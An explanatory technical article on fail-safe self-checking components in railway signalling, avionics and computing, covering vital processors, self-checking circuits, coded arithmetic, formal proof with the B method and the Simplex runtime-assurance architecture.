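# Fail-safe self-checking components: catching wrong outputs from parts that cannot be trusted

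## What a self-checking component does and when stopping is safe

A fail-safe self-checking component tests its own outputs and withholds any that may be wrong, so that the larger system it belongs to can go to a safe state, a condition the system can enter without causing harm. The component's checker determines whether an output may go out. The idea developed in railway signalling, avionics and fault-tolerant computing. Engineers now also use it to build safety-critical systems around off-the-shelf computers and machine-learning models that nobody can prove correct.

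In railway signalling, an interlocking is the logic that determines which signals may show green, based on the positions of the points and the presence of trains. For some fifty years it was built from relays. Rutherford's *Fail-Safe Microprocessor Interlocking* describes a replacement from the American firm General Railway Signal. The Vital Processor Interlocking (VPI) runs the same logic on a microprocessor. A false green signal could send a train into occupied track, and a microprocessor can fail in more ways than anyone can list in advance. The designers therefore made every green signal depend on fresh evidence that the computer was working.

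Once a second, VPI reads its inputs, evaluates a set of logical expressions and sets the signals. It uses two software channels that hold the same facts in different codes. The codeword for "true" at an input is not stored in permanent memory, so the computer can obtain it only by sending a test pattern through the input circuit, which passes the pattern only when the input is energised. Every 50 milliseconds, a series of tests generates a new set of checkwords, each confirming one feature of correct operation. A device called the vital driver turns a complete set into an electrical signal of an exact form and frequency. This destroys the checkwords, and each set produces only 50 milliseconds of signal. An analogue decoder recognises the signal and holds closed a relay that is the only source of power for the outputs. If a test fails or the processor freezes, the signal stops, the relay opens,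 and no lamp can show green.

### Missing, late and wrong outputs

A missing output is fairly easy to handle because the receiver needs only a timer to detect it. The receiver can also detect a late output with a clock, discard it and treat it as missing. Wrong outputs are harder to handle. A range check will catch a speed reading of minus 400 km/h, but not a reading of 80 when the train is doing 120, and the rest of the system will act on that reading as if it were correct. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between erratic wrong content, which is hard to handle, and omissions, which the surrounding system can notice in time. A checker turns wrong content into missing content without correcting it.

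On 23 July 2011, a fuse failed in a signal assembly near Wenzhou, China, and a signal kept showing a false green. Two high-speed trains collided, killing 40 people. Railway Gazette reported that the official investigation blamed "serious design flaws" in the signalling and train control equipment, as well as sloppy management and the mishandling of a lightning strike.

Engineers use four terms for how a component or system should behave when it fails. NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch printing of the European signalling standard EN 50129, calls an item fail-safe if it can still reach or stay in a safe state when it fails. A fail-silent component delivers either correct outputs or none. A fail-stop component halts on an internal failure before its effects are visible and lets others see that it has halted. This is a stronger guarantee than fail-silence, because a silent failed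 component can look the same as a working one with nothing to report. A fail-operational system keeps delivering the needed service after a failure, because stopping would be dangerous. Whether a component is fail-silent or fail-stop depends only on the component, but whether it is fail-safe also depends on what surrounds it. If a brake controller falls silent when the train should brake, the result is safe only if that silence applies the brakes.

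A train can usually stop when an error is detected, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so detecting an error in a critical function is of little use unless something else takes over. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) gives the usual levels of fault tolerance for civil transport aircraft. Automatic landing in all weathers, which is critical only during one phase of flight, is typically single fail-operational, meaning it must survive any one component failure. Fly-by-wire control, on which the aircraft depends throughout the flight, is typically double fail-operational.

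Systems that must keep running can still use self-checking components as building blocks. Nelson's *Fault-Tolerant Computing* describes a self-checking module made of two processors and a comparator, with a second identical module running beside it. When one module signals an error, the system disables it and the other continues. This design needs four processors and two comparators, twice as many of each as a design that is allowed to stop.

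Stopping is not always safe on a railway either. At Wenzhou, the defective signalling had stopped the first train for more than seven minutes on track where the faulty equipment no longer detected it, and the control centre cleared the second train to proceed. A stopped train is safe only while the rest of the system can detect it. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) reports a related problem in simulation. An AI system read the trackside signals, a "shield" accepted detections only where a signal was known to stand, and a second checker examined certificates for the detections. Adding the second checker to the shield made the results worse. The checker sometimes rejected a correct reading of a permission signal, and the reading then defaulted to "stop", which could lead to a safety-critical situation.

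### Three routes to fail-safety

For its two strictest grades of safety function, NEN's text requires that the system stay safe under any single random hardware fault that engineers recognise as possible. It allows three techniques. (A new edition, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), replaced the 2018 one in May 2026, and conflicting national standards must go by 31 May 2029. The significant changes in its foreword concern matters such as qualification tests, software tools and cybersecurity.)

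Inherent fail-safety relies on physics. One item performs the function alone, and every credible way it can fail is harmless. The classic example is the signalling relay whose armature drops under gravity when its coil loses current, so that a broken wire or a dead power supply opens the contacts. Microchip's *System Design Approach*, a chip maker's design guide, gives the example of a transformer that isolates two circuits. The voltage it can withstand depends on the barrier material and the distance between the coils, and neither changes in normal use. The technique suits simple parts but is not practical for a processor.

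With composite fail-safety, at least two independent items perform the function, and a non-restrictive action goes ahead only if enough of them agree. In a signalling system with two items, both must agree to show green, but either can force a red. Siemens' *Trackguard Westrace MkII* describes a later signalling computer that combines this two-out-of-two arrangement with modules that continually check their own operation and can shut themselves down.

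In reactive fail-safety, a single item performs the function and a fast, independent checker cuts off a wrong output. Microchip points out that the output may still be wrongly permissive for a moment before the cut-off. The checker can be much less powerful than the device it checks. VPI is largely reactive, since its checkwords test the work of one processor, but its final element is an inherently fail-safe relay. NEN's text expressly permits such combinations.

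Both the composite and the reactive technique must detect a failure and enforce a safe state within a limited time. In a reactive design, the total time from the failure to the safe state must be shorter than the longest wrong output that the controlled equipment can tolerate. The standard's example is a signalling relay that needs more than 100 milliseconds to respond, so a false command that lasts less than 100 milliseconds does not move it.

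In a composite design the danger is a second fault before the system has dealt with the first. Suppose each of two identical channels fails λ times an hour and the system needs *T* hours to detect a fault and enforce the safe state. Either channel may fail first, at a combined rate of 2λ, and the chance that the other fails within the window is about λ*T*. The dangerous rate is therefore roughly

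2λ²*T*.

With one failure per 10,000 hours in each channel and a window of one hour, this gives 2 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour. If the first fault goes undetected until maintenance at 1,000 hours, the standard gives a rate of about 10⁻⁵ an hour, only ten times better than a single channel. A second channel therefore adds rather little safety unless faults are detected promptly. The formula assumes that λ*T* is small and that no single cause makes both channels fail.

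### Random faults, design faults and target rates

That last assumption separates two kinds of fault. A random hardware fault, such as a flipped memory bit or a failed transistor, appears at an unpredictable time and usually in only one copy. A design fault is a mistake in the specification, the program or the trained model, so every copy has it. Two identical channels with a design fault will compute the same wrong answer and agree on it.

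VPI has this limit too. Its tests verify only that the computer has evaluated the logical expressions correctly. The signal engineer who wrote the expressions is responsible for making sure they describe a safe railway. Rutherford says the set must be "primordially safe", so that correct evaluation yields safe operation. If the engineer has left out a conflicting route, both software channels will leave it out, and the checkwords will still be correct.

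Hitt and Mulcare judged in 2001 that physical hardware faults were no longer the main threat to safety-critical avionics systems. The main threat had become failures that affect several redundant parts at once, and design faults are one cause of these. Their example is a design error in the floating-point unit of a widely used microprocessor, which returned wrong results even though nothing was physically broken. One defence is to run the same calculation on dissimilar computers, but this fails if their builders misread the same specification.

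Standards treat the two kinds of fault differently. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably a safety function must work. In railway signalling, each grade corresponds to a range of tolerable unsafe failures per hour for each function.

| SIL | Tolerable unsafe failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to just under 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
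| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to just under 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

The pair of channels with a one-hour window, at 2 × 10⁻⁸, falls in the SIL 3 band. To reach the SIL 4 band, it would have to detect and deal with a fault in less than half an hour. These rates cover only random faults. NEN's text states that it is not feasible to quantify failures from design faults, so it attaches to each grade a set of methods for specifying, building and testing the system. A system achieves a grade only if it meets both the target rate and the requirements for methods. Identical channels may share out the target for random failures, but using them does not relax the requirements for methods, because duplicating a design does not make it less likely to be wrong.

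### What a checker costs

Suppose a component produces 1,000 outputs and 10 are wrong. Its checker rejects 9 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 20 of the correct ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 970 | 1 | 971 |
| Withheld | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Total | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) expresses these four outcomes as probabilities. The checker catches 9 in 10 errors, a share known as its coverage. This reduces the share of wrong outputs among those delivered from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. However, the system receives 970 correct outputs instead of 990, and more than two thirds of the rejections are false alarms. A checker of this kind cannot increase the number of correct outputs, and at best it withholds only the 10 wrong ones.

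A stricter checker might catch the tenth error but raise 100 more false alarms. The strictest possible checker would reject everything, and Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues remark in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* that such a component is never wrong and never useful. Making a system safer in this way therefore reduces its availability, the share of time in which it does its job. How much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. Where the system can ask a second sensor or wait for the next camera frame, 29 rejections may have almost no effect. But after a detected hardware fault, railway practice requires the system to stay in its safe state until someone releases it through a controlled procedure, so one false alarm may stop traffic for a long time.

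Durmuş compares voting schemes for railway interlockings. One sets every output to its safe value as soon as the channels disagree about anything. Another sets only the disputed outputs to their safe values, which keeps more of the railway running. Majority voting among three channels accepts whatever two of them agree on, including a wrong decision.

In the example, ninety per cent coverage is far too low for a component that errs once in a hundred outputs. If the component delivered one output a second, as VPI does, a wrong one would get through 3.6 times an hour. Even if only one in a thousand of these were dangerous, the rate of dangerous outputs would be about 360 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

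Machine-learning classifiers, programs that assign an input such as a camera image to one of several classes, are wrong about that often or more in many tasks, and they ordinarily cannot withhold an answer. As Khokhar and colleagues explain, most of them compute a score for each class, with the scores adding up to 1, and output the class with the highest score. They give an answer whether the scores are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 or 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. They also give one for a picture of something absent from their training data, because the scores must still add up to 1, and some neural networks give high scores to inputs far from that data. The result is a wrong output that is plausible, well-formed and on time. It is also a design fault, so a second copy of the same model will repeat it. These problems have led to interest in classifiers that can reject an input and in checkers that do not simply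 trust the model's own confidence.

Several kinds of evidence help show whether a checker is good enough. Researchers can prove that a design catches every error of a stated class, and use probability models to estimate the remaining risk under stated assumptions. They can also run experiments, injecting faults or supplying difficult inputs and counting what real checkers miss. Operating records and accident reports cover faults that arose in service rather than ones researchers chose. Formal assessments show what standards bodies and independent assessors have accepted.

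## Proofs about hardware errors: duplicated processors, self-checking circuits and coded arithmetic

An ordinary processor chip can fail too often for the strictest safety functions. Schiffel (2011), in *Hardware Error Detection Using AN-Codes*, cites 50 to 200 failures per billion hours for chips with built-in error protection and more than 50,000 for chips without it. Even the protected chips fall short of SIL 4 if every failure is dangerous. Engineers therefore add a checker, and for hardware errors they can often prove what it will catch. Each proof holds only for the faults its author assumed, and only while certain parts keep working.

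### Duplication with comparison

The simplest design gives two processors the same program and the same inputs, and a comparator releases the output only if the results match. If at most one processor is faulty, the other produces the correct result, so a wrong result cannot match it and is not released. This proof doesn't require a list of the ways a processor can fail, but it does assume that the comparator works and that the second processor doesn't make the same mistake before the comparison.

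Running the program twice on one processor requires one fewer chip than running it on two, but gives a weaker guarantee. A passing disturbance will probably corrupt only one run, so comparing the results should reveal it, but a permanently damaged adder may produce the same wrong sum both times, and the comparison will then miss the error.

Airliner flight computers use a variant of duplication. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006) describes computers with a command channel, which moves the control surfaces, and a monitoring channel, which checks the command channel. Each channel has its own processor, memory, input and output circuits, power supply and software. If their results differ significantly, the channel that detects the difference opens relays that disconnect the computer from the outside. The monitoring channel can also put the actuator on standby by switching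 off a valve on it.

The word "significantly" is needed because two channels with different software and separate input circuits will seldom agree to the last digit, so the designers have to allow some tolerance. If they allow too little, the computer will raise false alarms, and if they allow too much, small errors will get through. The short proof for identical processors therefore covers only errors larger than the tolerance.

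When one computer drops out, another takes over. On the A340-600, any one of four command and monitor computers can control pitch. Three would meet the safety objectives, but Airbus added the fourth so that an airline can dispatch the aircraft with one computer out of order. The standby computers stay powered so that hidden faults appear before those computers are needed.

The two channels of one computer have different software but basically the same hardware design, so a hardware design fault could affect both. Airbus guards against this with two dissimilar types of computer. On the A380 the primary type uses a PowerPC processor and the secondary type a SHARC. Keeping them dissimilar has become harder as the number of component suppliers has fallen, because two teams choosing independently may well pick the same part. The teams now agree in advance to pick different ones. Traverse and colleagues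 report an A320 flight on which an air-conditioning failure caused an abnormal rise in temperature and both elevator and aileron computers stopped. They count this as a case in which dissimilarity helped to keep the system available. (A suspected malfunction in a computer of the same type preceded an A320's uncommanded pitch-down in 2025.)

Airbus relied on early tests with pilots as well as the argument for the architecture. Traverse (2026), in *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, recalls tests on Concorde in 1978 and on an A300 in 1983 and 1985, before the A320 entered service in 1988.

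### Checkers that reveal their own faults

A comparator can fail too. Suppose it has one output wire, which carries 1 for "match" and 0 for "mismatch". If a fault holds the wire at 1, the comparator's output is correct as long as the processors agree, but when they disagree it still signals a match and the wrong output gets through. A second comparator added to check the first could fail in the same way.

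*Design of Totally Self-Checking Check Circuits for m-Out-of-n Codes* (Anderson and Metze, 1973) describes checkers that signal an error when their input is invalid and also when they are faulty themselves, so nobody has to test them periodically. The inputs and outputs of these circuits are in code: some bit patterns are valid, and all others indicate an error.

*General Design Rules* (Smith and Metze, 1975), a report on building such checkers, gives definitions based on Anderson's doctoral thesis, all relative to a prescribed set of faults. A circuit is self-testing if every fault in the set produces an invalid output for at least one valid input. It is fault-secure if no fault in the set ever turns a valid input into an output that is valid but wrong. A circuit with both properties is totally self-checking. A checker must also be code-disjoint, which means that when it has no fault, every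 invalid input gives an invalid output.

A checker of this kind needs at least two output wires. By convention, 01 and 10 mean "valid", and 00 and 11 mean "error". Since each wire has to change between 0 and 1 in normal operation, a wire stuck at either value eventually produces 00 or 11.

The two-rail checker is a common example. In two-rail code, a pair of opposite bits represents each bit of data. To compare two processors, the designer inverts the outputs of one of them, so that corresponding bits form such pairs as long as the processors agree. One cell of the checker then combines two pairs, (a₀, a₁) and (b₀, b₁), into a single pair (z₀, z₁):

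z₀ = (a₀ AND b₀) OR (a₁ AND b₁)

z₁ = (a₀ AND b₁) OR (a₁ AND b₀)

| Situation | a₀a₁ | b₀b₁ | z₀z₁ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors agree | 10 | 10 | 10 | valid |
| Processors agree | 01 | 10 | 01 | valid |
| Processors disagree on bit a | 11 | 10 | 11 | error |
| Processors disagree on bit a | 00 | 10 | 00 | error |
| Processors agree, but the gate for "a₀ AND b₀" is stuck at 0 | 10 | 10 | 00 | error |

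The gate fault in the last row shows up the first time both pairs are 10. For the other three valid inputs the gate's output should be 0 anyway, so the fault does no harm. Checking the other gates in the same way shows that the cell is totally self-checking for single stuck wires. Cells can form a tree, and 31 of them reduce 32 pairs to one. The last pair still has to operate something that cuts off the output, and for that designers use a part that fails safely for physical reasons, such as the relay in VPI.

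The guarantee depends on the inputs the checker receives. Suppose the two pairs are always alike in normal operation, either both 10 or both 01. The gate for "a₀ AND b₁" then never has to output 1, so nobody will notice if it is stuck at 0. If the processors later disagree and the first pair is 11 while the second is 01, the cell outputs 10, and the error passes as valid. This could happen in signalling, where some outputs stay the same for long periods. Ozguner (1991) showed that for some restricted sets of inputs, no tree of two-rail cells can be fully tested, although other arrangements of the checker can.

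The other main assumption is the prescribed set of faults. Smith and Metze use the "stuck-at" model, in which a fault holds one or more wires at 0 or 1. They acknowledge that it leaves out some hardware failures, though it covers most of the more common ones. Their checkers handle any number of wires stuck at the same value. They assume that such a fault is detected before some wires are stuck at 0 and others at 1, so the time to detection matters here too.

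A self-checking circuit can take less area than full duplication, and this affects how best to build a system that must keep running. *Reliable fail-safe systems* compares two self-checking modules, joined by a fail-safe interface, with three ordinary modules and a majority vote. The pair is more reliable if self-checking adds no more than √3 − 1, or 73%, to the area of each module. A rough calculation gives the same limit. If an ordinary module fails with a small probability *p*, two of the three fail with probability about 3*p*². If failures grow in proportion to area and checking adds a fraction *h*, both self-checking modules fail with probability (1 + *h*)²*p*². These probabilities are equal when (1 + *h*)² = 3. Full duplication adds at least 100%, so by this measure Nelson's arrangement of four processors is slightly less reliable than three processors with a vote.

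### Fail-stop processors

When a checker halts a processor, other processors may have to take over its work. In 1983 Schlichting and Schneider defined the fail-stop processor as a building block for systems that can do this. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) describes a fail-stop processor as one that halts before an error is visible, lets other processors detect the halt, and has stable storage, a part of its memory that survives every failure and remains readable. Another processor can then continue the task using what is stored there.

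Finite hardware can only approximate an ideal fail-stop processor, because enough failures would disable any means of detecting errors. Schneider constructs a *k*-fail-stop processor, a group of ordinary processors that behaves like the ideal one unless more than *k* of its parts fail. It has *k* + 1 processors that run the program and 2*k* + 1 that each hold a copy of the stable storage. With at most *k* failures, at least one program processor is correct, so any error in the others causes a disagreement. A majority of the storage copies, at least *k* + 1, also remain correct.

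Tolerating one failure takes two processors to run the program and three to hold the stored data. Each time the program writes a result, both program processors send a write request to all three storage processors. The storage processors follow an agreement protocol, so they detect a faulty sender that sends them different requests. They store the result only if both requests arrive and are identical. Otherwise they set a variable named "failed" to true, order the program processors to halt, and accept no further changes. Any other processor can read that variable and take the majority value of the stored data.

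The total is (*k* + 1) + (2*k* + 1) = 3*k* + 2 ordinary processors, or five for one failure. (The paper prints 3*k* + 1, which is not the sum of its two figures.) Sharing storage processors reduces the number needed. An application that needs ten processors and must survive one failure requires eleven fail-stop processors, which would take 55 ordinary ones if nothing were shared. If three storage processors can serve all eleven, the total falls to 25. Running everything in triplicate with a majority vote would take 30, but it would hide the failure without any delay for recovery.

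Schneider's proof makes no assumption about how a faulty processor behaves, whereas the proofs for self-checking circuits need a list of faults. It does assume that processors fail independently, that their clocks are synchronised, that messages arrive intact, and that the receiver can confirm who sent them. A program error present in every copy violates the assumption of independent failure. Schneider thought the construction might be too expensive for all but the most demanding applications.

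The requirement that others can detect the halt matters for safety because, if two processors disagree about whether a third has halted, one of them may take over while the third is still acting. In *PADRE*, Essamé, Arlat and Powell warn more generally that redundancy added to keep a system available can create safety problems. Their protocol manages a pair of units in a driverless train control system so that the second unit adds availability without reducing safety.

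### Coded arithmetic

Duplication needs a second processor and self-checking circuits need purpose-built hardware. Coded arithmetic allows a single ordinary, untrusted processor to produce evidence that it has calculated correctly.

The simplest version, the AN code, multiplies every number by a constant *A*. With *A* = 11, the values 5 and 3 become 55 and 33. The processor adds them to get 88, which divides evenly by 11 to give the answer, 8. If a flipped bit turns 88 into 89, dividing by 11 leaves a remainder of 1 and the checker rejects the result. Any odd *A* greater than 1 catches any single-bit flip, because a flip changes the number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of such an *A*.

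Some errors produce another multiple of 11. If the processor subtracts instead of adding, it gets 22, which passes the check and decodes to 2. If it fetches the wrong variable, such as a coded 7 instead of the 3, it gets 55 + 77 = 132, which is also divisible by 11.

To catch such errors, each variable gets a signature, a fixed number smaller than *A* that the checker's designers know in advance. With signatures 2 and 4, the coded values become 55 + 2 = 57 and 33 + 4 = 37. Their sum is 94, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11, the sum of the two signatures. Subtracting instead of adding gives 20, with a remainder of 9. If the coded 7 has the signature 5, fetching it instead of the coded 3 gives 57 + 82 = 139, with a remainder of 7. The checker rejects both results.

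The check still accepts an old value of the right variable. Suppose the second variable was 4 in the previous cycle, with the code 44 + 4 = 48, and the processor failed to store the new value. The sum is 57 + 48 = 105. The remainder is 6, as expected, but the result decodes to 9 instead of 8. Adding a time stamp, a number that changes every cycle, to each coded value exposes the error. If the stamp was 0 in the previous cycle and is 1 now, the current values are 58 and 38. Their sum is 96, and the expected remainder is 2 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 8. With the old 48, the sum is 106 and the remainder is 7, so the checker rejects it.

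Schiffel compares what the three versions can detect:

| Error | Multiple of *A* only | With signature | With signature and time stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted value | yes | yes | yes |
| Faulty calculation | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrong variable | no | yes | yes |
| Wrong operation | no | yes | yes |
| Stale value | no | no | yes |

Here "yes" means "with high probability", because, as *A Brief Survey of Non-Residue Based Computational Error Correction* (2016) points out, any wrong number that is a multiple of *A* passes the simple code. About one number in *A* is a multiple of *A*, so a random corruption goes undetected with probability about 1/*A*. That is far too high for *A* = 11, but each extra bit in *A* roughly halves it.

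Real errors are not uniformly random, however, and 1/*A* is only an average, so with a badly chosen *A* far more errors can go undetected. If *A* is a power of two, multiplying by it only shifts the bits to the left and leaves the upper ones unprotected. With *A* = 8, the value 5 becomes 40, and one flipped bit turns that into 56, a valid code for 7. Schiffel calculated how often flips of one to seven bits would go undetected in 64-bit codewords. Of four large primes, 2,147,483,647 did much worse than the other three when only a few bits flipped. It equals 2³¹ − 1, so two flips, one adding 2³¹ and the other subtracting 1, change the codeword by exactly *A*. Four non-prime numbers of similar size did several orders of magnitude better than the primes, which surprised Schiffel. She recommends checking each candidate for *A* in this way before using it.

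Coding also makes calculation slower and more awkward. Multiplying 55 by 33 gives 1,815, which contains the factor 11 twice, so the processor must divide by 11 to get 165, the code for 15. It must divide after multiplying, because dividing one of the inputs first would leave that number briefly unprotected. With signatures, multiplication needs further corrections, and Schiffel knew of no simple way to divide.

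### The coded processor and SACEM

In the 1980s a French consortium turned these ideas into the coded processor for SACEM, a train control system on line A of the RER, the Paris regional railway. The line was at capacity, and its operator, RATP, wanted to run trains closer together than the traditional signalling allowed. Chartier (2007), in *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems*, explains that SACEM needed computers to control the speed and spacing of trains, and that RATP had to deal with hardware errors and software faults separately. RATP used the coded processor to deal with hardware errors.

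Dollé (2007), an engineer at Siemens, gives the form of the code. The processor stores each variable *X* as a pair of whole numbers. One is the ordinary value *X*F. The other is a control part,

*X*C = −(2ᵏ*X*F mod *A*) + *B*X + *D*,

where *B*X is the signature and *D* the time stamp. The number 2ᵏ*X*F + *X*C is therefore always a multiple of *A* plus the signature and the stamp, as in the worked example. For *A* = 11, 2ᵏ = 16, a value of 5, a signature of 2 and a stamp of 0, the control part is −3 + 2 = −1. The combined number is 80 − 1 = 79, or 7 × 11 + 2. The advantage of this form is that the program can read the ordinary value without decoding it.

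The signature of each result depends only on the operations in the program, not on the data. A separate tool can therefore analyse the source code before the train runs and calculate each output's expected signature. These signatures are stored in permanent memory. At the end of every cycle, a hardware device called the dynamic controller compares them with the ones the processor has produced. If they differ, it sets all outputs to their restrictive state. Chartier adds that the system reads its outputs back to check them, and that extra codes detect a jump to the wrong part of the program.

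The processor, its memory and its operating system can therefore be ordinary products. The compiler, which translates the source code into machine instructions, needs no special approval either, because a translation error would change the signatures. The set of parts that must work is much smaller. Schiffel names the device that checks and decodes the outputs, and the clock that supplies the time stamp. Dollé says the dynamic controller is inherently fail-safe.

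Protection against compiler errors depends on the compiler and the signature tool not making the same mistake. Dollé justifies this assumption by their separate origins. The compiler is a commercial Ada compiler, while the signature tool was written specially for the coded processor. The argument is reasonable but not a proof, since two teams can misread the same language rule.

In Siemens' applications *A* is about 10¹⁴, so the comparison has about a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of accepting a wrong value. Dollé concludes that safety depends only on the size of the code, not on the reliability of the hardware. The arithmetic supports this as long as errors are random. Even if a processor corrupted a result every second, the check would accept a wrong one only about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ times an hour. Chartier gives theoretical rates of 10⁻¹² an hour for the coded processor alone and 10⁻⁹ once transmission between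 train and track is included, so the data link contributes almost all of the calculated risk. In the abstract for *Vital Software*, Dollé claims that the method detects "any" run-time error, which is slightly too strong because the check is probabilistic.

The way a program applies the code may also leave errors undetected. In 1989 Forin, who introduced the signatures and the time stamp, described the coded processor, including a method for counting passes through a loop. Schiffel points out that, with this method, a processor could skip the loop entirely without detection. She also found the description too incomplete to show how much of the coding was automatic. Forin's approach requires every movement of data to be known in advance, which rules out programs that allocate memory as they run. Schiffel wrote an interpreter and a compiler to remove this restriction, and injected errors to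 measure what they miss.

Siemens later moved the coding to a coprocessor, freeing the main Pentium processor for other work, and sold the result as Digisafe. CLEARSY, a French safety engineering firm, has put its communication protocol on a Siemens industrial controller to operate platform screen doors, as CLEARSY's *DIGISAFE* describes.

### American and later vital processors

General Railway Signal's VPI applies similar ideas to logic instead of arithmetic. The company had been developing them since 1975 under the name Safety Assurance Logic. Rutherford explains that every codeword in VPI includes the identity of the item it describes, which serves the same purpose as a signature. Evaluating an expression gives the codeword for "true" only if the processor has used the right items, in the right states and in the right order. Only the codeword for "false" is readily available, so a fault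 can easily make a result false but can hardly make it true. A false result normally withholds a permission. Constantly renewing the checkwords also confirms that the data are current, much as the French time stamp does.

Both designs need only one main processor, which saved more money when processors were expensive. Some newer systems use two again. *Bi-processeur et preuve formelle pour automatismes SIL4* (2023) combines two processors with formal proof. CLEARSY (2023) sells a SIL 4 computer on a board the size of a credit card, with a formally proven software library that runs the safety tests, so the customer has to develop only the application.

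### Correct execution and correct programs

All these proofs are about whether a program is executed correctly. If the program itself contains a mistake, a self-checking circuit will pass on the wrong result as a valid codeword, and the coded processor will produce the expected signatures. Dollé says that the coded processor, by its nature, gives no protection against design errors.

According to Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, SACEM behaved unsafely during tests on the line after its software had passed validation. Experts then annotated the code with formal statements of what must be true before and after each part runs, and proved by hand that the code satisfied them. Dollé reports that this work found about twenty design errors and was very expensive. Bonvoisin writes that RATP had detected no unsafe behaviour in SACEM after 26 years of operation.

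For Météor, the driverless metro line 14 that opened in 1998, RATP required its supplier to use proof from the start. The supplier used the B method, invented by Jean-Raymond Abrial, who had been one of the experts on SACEM. Developers write a mathematical specification and refine it in steps until it is detailed enough to translate into a program. At each step, software generates the statements that must hold for the new version to agree with the previous one, and the developers must prove them all. Chartier counts 27,800 such statements for Météor, all proved, and 86,000 lines of safety-critical Ada code.

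Dollé illustrates the method with the simple rule that a train inside a forbidden zone must apply its emergency brake. The specification treats the train and the zone as sets of positions and requires braking exactly when the sets overlap. The program replaces the sets with their end points, *a* to *b* for the train and *c* to *d* for the zone, and compares these in a series of cases. Each case requires the proof of one statement. Dollé leaves one proof to the reader, for the case in which the program does not brake because *b* ≤ *c*. The statement cannot be proved as printed, because if *b* = *c*, the train and the zone share a point and the specification requires braking. The condition should be *b* < *c*. A test would reveal this error only if it placed a train exactly at the edge of the zone, but any attempt at the proof would fail.

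Siemens combines the B method with the coded processor. The proofs connect the specification to the detailed model, two independent translators turn that model into Ada, and the coded processor checks during operation that the machine carries out the Ada program. This combination eliminated software unit tests. Bonvoisin reports that the Météor software had needed no modification since it entered service.

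Dollé acknowledges weak points in the chain. The B language cannot express timing directly, so the proofs assume that the hardware runs the program at constant intervals. The modules that handle inputs, outputs and track data connect to code outside the proof. Above all, the first specification is an ordinary document, and engineers have only review and functional tests to establish that the mathematical version means the same thing. Even if the braking rule is proved correct, it may fail to stop a train if someone has recorded the wrong location for the forbidden zone. RATP has built a separate tool to check such data against formal rules. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that safety-critical software could "almost be considered as mastered", but that this was far from true of the railway system as a whole.

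## Proofs about behaviour: a simple checker beside a complex controller

If a program instructs a train to pass a red signal, the coded processor will carry out the instruction correctly. To stop the train, a checker has to examine what the instruction would do on the track. This check doesn't depend on how the instruction came about, so it gives the same protection against a flipped memory bit, a programming mistake and a badly trained neural network. But its designers need a rule that identifies dangerous instructions and a safe action to replace them.

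### Sha's Simplex architecture

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with two sorting programs: a fast one that is too complex to verify, and bubble sort, which is slow but which engineers can prove correct. The fast program runs first, and a checker makes one pass through its result to see whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the result is late, bubble sort runs instead. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort may need 499,500. The order check alone would accept the result of a program that deleted every item, because an empty list counts as sorted. Sha therefore lets the fast program move items only through a verified routine that cannot add, delete or change any.

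Controllers are harder to check, because often nobody can say which command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether a simpler, trusted controller could still rescue the system after a doubtful command. If it could, the command is safe to execute. In this design, called the Simplex architecture, a checker switches between an untrusted controller for normal operation and a trusted one that is simple enough to verify. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. The untrusted part can even be a person. For example, some hospital pumps let patients press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to remain safe whatever the patient does.

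Simplex was originally meant to let engineers replace software in factories and defence systems without stopping them. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, point out that majority voting makes this difficult. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the system fails. To demonstrate Simplex, Sha and colleagues used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless something keeps moving its base. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, these changes could improve the control but never make it worse.

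The Boeing 777 has a similar pair of controllers. Its normal flight control software is new and complex, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the 747. Sha says the aircraft, under the normal controller, should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable. Here, trust in the simpler controller came largely from more than 25 years of use.

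### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The trusted controller can do only one thing, which is to brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes take hold 0.5 seconds after the checker's decision. The vehicle travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, so it needs 50 m to stop. In general, with speed *v*, delay *τ* and deceleration *a*, the trusted controller can still prevent a collision if the distance *d* to the obstacle satisfies

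*d* ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*).

States that satisfy this condition are recoverable. The checker must act before the vehicle leaves them, and it must act early because it runs only at intervals. Suppose it runs ten times a second and finds the vehicle 51 m from the obstacle, which is still recoverable. If it doesn't brake, the distance at the next check is 49 m, and even if it brakes then, the vehicle will hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s. The checker must therefore brake at any distance below 52 m. With only two checks a second, the threshold would be 60 m.

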